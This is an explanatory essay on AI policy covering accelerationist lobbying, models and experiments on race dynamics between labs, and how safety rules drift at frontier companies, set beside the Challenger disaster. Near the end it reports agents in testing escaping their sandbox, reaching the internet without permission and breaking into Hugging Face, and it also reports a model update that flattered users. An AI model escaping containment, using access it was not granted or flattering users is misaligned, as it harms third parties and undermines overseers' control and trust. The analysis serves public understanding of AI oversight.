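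The technology industry had allies in the White House, but Congress was less cooperative. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California passed a law on the safety of frontier models that September, and New York's governor signed a weakened RAISE Act in December.

During 2026, politicians had more reason to listen to accelerationists' opponents. Sun visited Washington in February and March and, according to Qureshi's summary, had the impression that policymakers went from dismissing AI to scrambling for ideas between the two trips because their constituents were worried. She met union representatives, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights, some of whom had begun to work together against data centres or against federal limits on state AI laws. Most of them cared more about the power of rich companies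 than about rogue AI, but they still make it politically riskier to promise that AI will be developed as fast as possible.

### Belief or business?

A company that opposes safety rules may believe in accelerationism, or it may just not want to pay for compliance. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that both effective altruism and e/acc put only a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. That is too harsh a description to fit everyone involved. Opposing regulation doesn't require writing about the Crooks fluctuation theorem, and Verdon's post-humanism has no obvious appeal to customers.

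Accelerationист beliefs and business interests are easiest to tell apart when they favor different policies. For example, Leading the Future supports the campaign for a single national AI policy in place of separate state laws. A company with customers in every state has a reason to want this, since following 50 sets of rules is expensive. But Jezos and bayeslord argued that variety makes a society more adaptable, and they liked the idea of many small jurisdictions competing for people and money. By that argument, it should be good for 50 states to try 50 approaches to AI. An accelerationist could still prefer one light national law to several strict state ones, but that would be a compromise with the theory.

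The fight over SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also shows that people can oppose the same law for different reasons. Large companies had an obvious interest in defeating it. Others feared it would threaten open-source AI, models that anyone can download and change. Buterin disagreed, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt. He objected instead that cost was a poor measure of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported training a very good model for about $6 million (a figure that left out its earlier research). Someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same objection.

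The influence of accelerationist ideas is easier to see in language and personnel than in any particular law. The ideas gave opponents of regulation a moral argument, which let them present what could have looked like self-interest as a defence of progress. Such an argument can matter a great deal in politics, though the companies that opposed regulation would probably have lobbied for much the same things without it.

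### Their answer to calls for a slowdown

Accelerationists had worked out their case against a slowdown well before September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman agreed. In April, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presented a debate between Verdon and Buterin about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon wanted to push forward as quickly as possible, while Buterin wanted more careful acceleration that avoids concentrated power and loss of control. The firm has also released an episode, *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

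The old insult "doomer," meant for timid people who don't build anything, fits Amodei and Altman badly because they run two of the companies that have built the most. Critics also can't easily claim that the two men have failed to see what AI can do. Accelerationists could instead accuse them of protecting their businesses, since a slowdown might make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

That suspicion is reasonable, and it is consistent with what e/acc's founders wrote about central control in 2022. Whoever enforced a pause would have a great deal of power over a very valuable technology. But this is an argument about who should control a slowdown, and it doesn't show that going faster is safe. Buterin also fears concentrated power, so his plan would require three separate signatures to keep the chips running, at least one from a body with no military ties.

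## Does competition itself make people choose less safety?

Many people who work on AI expect the race between frontier labs to make their products less safe, even though competition between companies usually gives customers better products, and sometimes safer ones. If testing takes time and the first company to finish wins most of the money, the company that tests least has an advantage, and its rivals have to test less too or lose. This pressure, often called race dynamics, is hard to measure. Theorists have modeled it mathematically, two researchers have tested it on paid volunteers, and the labs' reactions to each other's launches provide some further evidence.

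### A model of the race

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The outcome depends on four things:

- **Capability** (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
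- **Safety** (*s*) is what a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity** (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- **Information** is what the teams know about capability: nothing, only their own, or everyone's.

Each team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%, compared with 10% if the first team had won.

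Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability and that one of the *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

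*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they hate losing more and when skill matters less.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the capability gap between them. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to the gap divided by the enmity *e*, the level at which the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. At full enmity, a leader 0.8 ahead chooses 80% safety, and a leader only 0.1 ahead chooses 10%.

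A team that didn't know the race was so close would have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut would probably not decide the result. Teams that know only their own capability have an incentive somewhere in between. The strong ones can be careful, while the weak ones take risks because they would otherwise expect to lose.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

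| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Teams can be more dangerous when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but they are safer if skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capability ranging only up to 0.5, the risk is 67% if teams know everyone's capability and 78% if they know only their own.

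Nobody can measure enmity between OpenAI and Google on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single winner, although several labs have sold similar AI systems side by side for years. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. An executive who expects to escape the worst of it would take more risks than the model predicts.

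The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety always slows development. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a commenter suggested that developers would need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. For example, the training that made ChatGPT refuse some harmful requests also made it much better at following instructions. But spending a month checking whether a finished AI model could help someone make a biological weapon delays the launch and does little for ordinary users.

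The number of competing teams is also hard to establish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. But very few of those programmes could have afforded to train a frontier model, so the number of teams that matter to the race is much smaller.

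### Testing the idea on volunteers

Models show what perfectly calculating teams would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how real people behaved in a similar race. Han also co-wrote *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier paper that models safe development as slower and more expensive.

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

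Unsafe also paid more right away. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner of a race risked a "setback", in which they would lose everything they had earned in that race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

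Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 60% and the game lasts five rounds. Ana plays Unsafe twice and Ben always plays Safe. Ana wins by 6 steps to 5, with a 24% risk of a setback (two-fifths of 60%). She earns about 82 units on average, compared with 55 if she had always played Safe too and tied. But if both always play Unsafe, they tie, each faces a 60% risk, and each earns only 24 units on average. If the maximum risk were 10%, they would average 54 units each, almost as much as if both always played Safe.

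### What the players did

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and those predictions failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but found no such link.

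The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that the first results didn't fit their model. This group played Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But they ran the three groups in different months and with different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other personal characteristics, they could no longer rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

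The findings in the paper's title and conclusion are **exploratory**, meaning the researchers found them by searching the data after the main predictions had failed. Such findings are more likely to be flukes, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this.

The clearest exploratory finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one of the main analyses, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could just about explain the difference.

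The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left how the player had begun out of the analysis. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, however, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again.

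People may still have been afraid of falling behind. Playing Unsafe puts people ahead, so habitual risk-takers tend to lead and cautious players tend to trail, which could hide the effect of fear. People who played Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later. Giving randomly chosen players a head start could help separate habit from fear.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model of a population in which people copy successful strategies. Always playing Unsafe did best at the lowest risk, starting Unsafe and then copying the rival did best at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying the rival did best at 90%. The model reproduces the general pattern in the data, but they built it after seeing the data, and it fits best when simulated players copy success only weakly and behave quite randomly. When they copy success strongly, Unsafe play almost disappears at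 the highest risk, whereas real players still chose it more than half the time.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that every player had a rival. It can show how people respond to a rival's moves, but not whether having a rival makes them less safe. Some players might have chosen Unsafe just as often on their own, because it paid more. A better test would randomly assign some people to play alone for the same rewards, with a target to reach instead of a rival to beat.

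Earlier experiments offer limited evidence. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in contests often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything, though the results depend on the rules and on who is playing. None of these contests is much like running an AI company. In the AI race game, a player could avoid a setback by losing on purpose, but a lab that came second would still be exposed to a global catastrophe.

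### Code red at Google and OpenAI

Competition from OpenAI changed Google's schedule for AI products. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai moved teams onto AI products, and Google announced Bard less than seven weeks after the report.

This episode also provides the best evidence about safety. In January 2023, the same newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical. Google also intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. That is direct evidence that competition made a company willing to take more risk. It doesn't show whether, or by how much, the reviews got worse, or whether Google had been too cautious before. A faster review isn't necessarily less careful, since a review can take months simply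 because nobody has time to read the file.

OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, in November. In a memo, Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, though Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said the model had been in development for many months.

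Altman's memo reportedly delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, so the code red took time away from other products. It may also have taken time away from safety work, but the reports didn't show that. Better reliability could even have made ChatGPT safer. To tell whether safety work suffered, outsiders would need to know when testing began, when the testers wanted it to end, and which problems were still open at launch.

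On 17 January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's o3-mini model was a couple of weeks away. DeepSeek released its R1 model three days later. On 27 January, after American technology shares fell sharply, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, in line with what he had said on 17 January. His promise to hurry is better evidence of how he wanted OpenAI to appear than of a change in that model's schedule.

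David Sacks also said that DeepSeek's release of R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so the release gave Sacks a new reason to defend a decision Trump had made anyway.

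### Can talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They argued that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to hurry even if it is mistaken, and the rival may then hurry in response.

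Something similar happened with nuclear missiles in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the warnings helped justify a large American build-up. This put the United States well ahead and gave the Soviets a reason to catch up.

AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China for years. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the safety bill SB 1047 would let China take the lead.

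Politicians make the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The paper calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up oversight in the name of national security. People who profit from such arguments deserve suspicion, but their claims about China could still be true.

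According to an article in Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. China's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The state has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, and such a project would be hard to hide. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans quickly. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't an independent check on his earlier argument.

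*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, the US government could slow most of the leading companies at once by applying the same rules to all of them. The argument that regulation would let China win depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are, and on whether they would slow down too.

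Governments would also have less reason to race if they believed that winning recklessly could destroy the winner. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going fast whatever the other does. The paper disputes this, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. A country that thought uncontrolled AI would probably ruin both sides would prefer to go slowly as long as its rival did. The main problem would then be trust, which inspections could help build.

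The evidence that race talk changes behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Race talk could be self-fulfilling in this way, but one remark can't show that the plan changed Chinese policy.

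Race talk also doesn't explain all competitive pressure. After ChatGPT came out, Google would have feared for its search engine even if nobody had called the situation a race. Such talk doesn't rule out cooperation either. In September 2026, Axios reported that the US and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, after nearly a decade of warnings that each was trying to beat the other.

### When rivals compete to be safer

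Companies can also lose business by being careless. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a variant of Han's race model, developers who skip precautions may be found out, and then nobody buys their product. Suppose Ana, in the five-round example above, faced a separate chance of being exposed and losing everything. That chance would have to be about one in three before her two Unsafe moves left her worse off on average than playing Safe throughout.

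Other industries suggest that competition's effect on safety depends on who gets hurt. When the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, competition grew sharply, but accident rates kept falling. Passengers and pilots both want safe flights because a crash could kill them. Even so, the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers.

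Vehicle emissions tests show the opposite incentive, because customers want a pass and the pollution harms other people. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests in a 2013 paper and found that garages with more competition nearby passed more cars. The study was observational, so busy areas could differ in other ways, but it is better evidence on competition than the AI race game because the amount of competition actually varied.

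Competition probably does least for safety when the people harmed would be people who never bought the product. Businesses don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, so labs have a good reason to compete on preventing that. But few customers would pay extra, or wait two months, for a model that is less useful to a stranger planning a biological attack.

A public mistake can quickly damage a company's reputation. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That mistake was embarrassing and anyone could check it, but investors can't easily punish a lab for skipping a test that the public has never heard of.

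Liability could protect people who aren't customers by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. It may have been planning them already, but the lawsuit and the publicity gave it a strong reason to act. The threat of a lawsuit works less well against the worst risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no courts left to hear the case if it killed everyone.

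Reputation and liability both depend on outsiders finding out what a company did, so Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency and monitoring. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because their model concerns information about capability. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is about to overtake it, but a reason not to skip safety tests if it learns that the rival has finished its own. In practice, these two kinds of information are hard to separate, because competitors can also learn how good a model is from a report on its dangerous abilities. A lab could give the full results to a regulator or an outside auditor and publish only whether it had completed the tests it promised.

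## How do safety rules weaken inside companies that mean to keep them?

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA, the US space agency, had known for years that gas was damaging the seals in those joints. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan read the records in the National Archives and found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. She had begun studying the launch because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, with managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

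In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described the **normalization of deviance** at NASA, in which people gradually accept a practice that breaks a safety norm because nothing has gone wrong yet. Her work is relevant to frontier labs because they also have written safety procedures and many employees who want to follow them.

### How damaged seals became normal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and engineers packed the joint with putty to keep burning gas away from both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody expected the gas to touch either ring.

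A test in 1977 showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joint open instead of closing it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed. NASA then accepted more and more damage:

- **November 1981:** Gas burned 0.053 inches off a ring on the second shuttle flight. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.
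- **December 1982:** Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch.
- **February 1984:** Two more rings came back damaged. Thiokol had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. Marshall therefore recorded the damage as no reason to hold up future launches.
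- **January 1985:** After the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), engineers found soot behind the first ring in both boosters. Heat had also reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable.
- **June 1985:** Inspectors found that a ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

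At each step, engineers compared the latest damage with the damage they had already accepted. If they had compared it with the original expectation of no damage, even the first burned ring would have been alarming.

Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons why the warnings looked less serious at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and the latest fix seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. The rest became routine, because damage appeared so often that people took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

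One of the safety checks made the damage more likely. Technicians tested the seals by blowing air between the rings. Higher pressure gave a more reliable result, but it also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the rings. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with problems rose from 12% at the lowest pressure to 88% at the highest. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about this link but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the joints passed the test.

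### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they did not want to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by this advice but that he would not launch against it. When someone asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

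Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. Lund said he realised only several days later that the roles had switched.

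Nobody could have met that standard of proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints had held, so an engineer who had proved that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

The Challenger engineers had better evidence than they used. In the commission's list of earlier flights, all four with joints colder than 65°F had signs of hot gas at the rings between booster segments. Only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered had such signs. The night before the launch, engineers and managers compared damaged flights only with each other, which hid the link between cold and damage.

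### Four mechanisms

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in a similar way. They compare Challenger with the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. From the research on such disasters, they take four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure:** Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who want a delay have to prove their case.
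- **False assurance from prior success:** People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** The division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** Inspectors become too close to a company, or the company takes over much of its own inspection.

The paper is mainly theoretical and analyses few specific decisions by AI companies. The public record contains several decisions that can test it.

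### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing its Preparedness Framework, which says how it will test for catastrophic risks. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed these tests into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The company replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

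There is no public sign that the short tests missed anything catastrophic. The model's highest risk rating in OpenAI's later safety report was medium, for persuasion, which was within the company's limit for release. But a good outcome is weak evidence that a week was enough for testing, just as a safe shuttle landing was weak evidence that the O-rings were sound.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing before its release in 2023, and one of its testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. For o3, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and its head of safety systems thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

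OpenAI's explanation may be partly right. Software can run tests in an hour that used to take a person a week, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor may need fewer new tests. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. For each model, OpenAI could publish how many serious problems testers found on each day of testing. If testers had stopped finding any well before the launch, the shorter schedule would be easy to defend.

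### Rules rewritten with rivals in mind

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason was that such a release could change the overall level of risk. If people can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, restricting it at OpenAI may not protect anyone.

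OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are better than nothing, but the last is weak if the other developer has hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them all. The clause allows a response similar to that of players in the race experiment, who were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so.

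The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. GPT-4o had received its highest rating in that category. OpenAI may have concluded that the framework was the wrong place to deal with persuasion, or it may have found the category inconvenient.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

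Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In place of the pledge, it promised regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals. Chris Painter of METR understood the reasons but told Time that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

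Painter's fear closely resembles what Vaughan described. But NASA's managers did not notice how far their standards had moved, whereas Anthropic announced its rule change and explained it. Outsiders could object immediately, and many did. Openly repealing a rule is more honest than pretending to keep it, but it can leave just as little protection.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company's revisions should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. By this test, both revisions look partly like drift, because OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does and Kaplan cited competitors as a reason. Anthropic's point about unclear test results counts as learning.

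But the test is too simple, because a rival's behaviour can be a good reason to change a rule that only works when everyone follows it. The test also covers only what companies write down. Both companies paused some work later in 2026, so a weaker written rule does not always mean less caution in practice.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Six years later, the company published an account of its approach to safety that attributed this caution to outdated thinking. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the new account favoured releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Boisjoly had also complained that the burden of proof was reversed before the Challenger launch, so that engineers had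 to show it was unsafe.

Brundage accepted that an immediate release of GPT-2 would probably have been fine, but he did not think the caution was excessive, because OpenAI did not know that at the time. It is right to judge a safety decision by what people knew when they made it, though this is hard to keep doing after several feared disasters have failed to happen.

A month later, OpenAI had a small but well-documented failure of this kind when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Like Boisjoly, they had a well-founded worry but no numbers. The automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It withdrew the update within days and later wrote that the release had been the wrong call. OpenAI then said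 it would treat such problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

Past success is still some evidence. A rough statistical rule is that after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. That record could rule out a one-in-three chance of disaster per flight, but not a one-in-ten chance. The rule also assumes that every trial is alike, and Challenger's final launch was much colder than any earlier shuttle launch.

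A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use every day builds up a track record much faster than a space shuttle does. That record is good evidence about ordinary harms, such as rude or false answers, but much weaker evidence about the next model, which will have abilities that nobody has tried before.

### What OpenAI's teams knew in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The incident prompted similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta.

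Several teams at OpenAI had seen part of the problem. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives the sequence. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another team found more evidence after an automated alert. An outage on 5 July led to a security investigation. The break-in occurred on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what had happened. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* adds that the people handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

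This looks like structural secrecy, though somewhat different from what Vaughan found at NASA. Everyone at NASA knew the O-rings were burning, but senior managers relied on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was. At OpenAI, different groups seem to have held different pieces of information, and for weeks nobody put them together.

It is less clear that haste was to blame. Engadget notes that the agents ran with limited protections because the setup was for research rather than a public product. Companies had written many of their safety rules to apply at release, and this danger arose earlier. No published account shows that anyone ignored a warning in order to meet a deadline.

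David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, blames haste. After leaving, he published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thinks the industry relies too much on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down.

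Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because he helped write the rules he now considers inadequate. But it comes from one person who had already decided to leave, and his general description of the culture can't explain why particular teams missed specific warnings.

### Who checks the company?

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine the incident. They had six days to review more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. Because there was so much material, they did much of the analysis with an OpenAI model that had been involved in the activity. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had started weeks earlier. It also gave them no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

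Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they could see. According to a statement in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own review had external advisers and oversight from the Safety and Security Committee, which is also part of OpenAI.

Barkett and colleagues compare such arrangements with the certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. The comparison is fair in one respect, since AI companies write most of their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

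The word "erosion" fits AI badly, though. The FAA had independent authority that it gradually handed over, while frontier labs began with almost no outside oversight. They arguably had more by late 2026, when METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying its pace, but outsiders can see only what a company agrees to show them.

### What it costs to object

Safety rules often depend on an employee being willing to annoy colleagues just before a launch. For a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and three co-authors interviewed about two dozen people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had little formal authority, so they had to persuade product teams to cooperate. This was hard because the teams organised their work around launches and measured success with numbers, while ethical problems were difficult to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics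 workers relied on.

Ali and her co-authors concluded that companies had left individuals to bear the risk of raising concerns. Someone who objected close to a launch could get a reputation for being difficult, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. A company can therefore publish good principles and still leave it to one junior employee to stop a product that everyone else wants to release.

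David Gray Widder and colleagues found similar problems among software engineers in general in a 2023 study based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with people on five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from bugs to whether their industry should exist. Most of them could notice ethical problems without help, but they often lacked the power to fix them. Some could not afford to lose their jobs, and others would have lost their visas too.

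Both studies relied on volunteers, who may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, and neither concentrated on frontier labs. Top AI researchers are harder to replace than most engineers, which should make it easier for them to speak up, but they also have more money to lose. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it.

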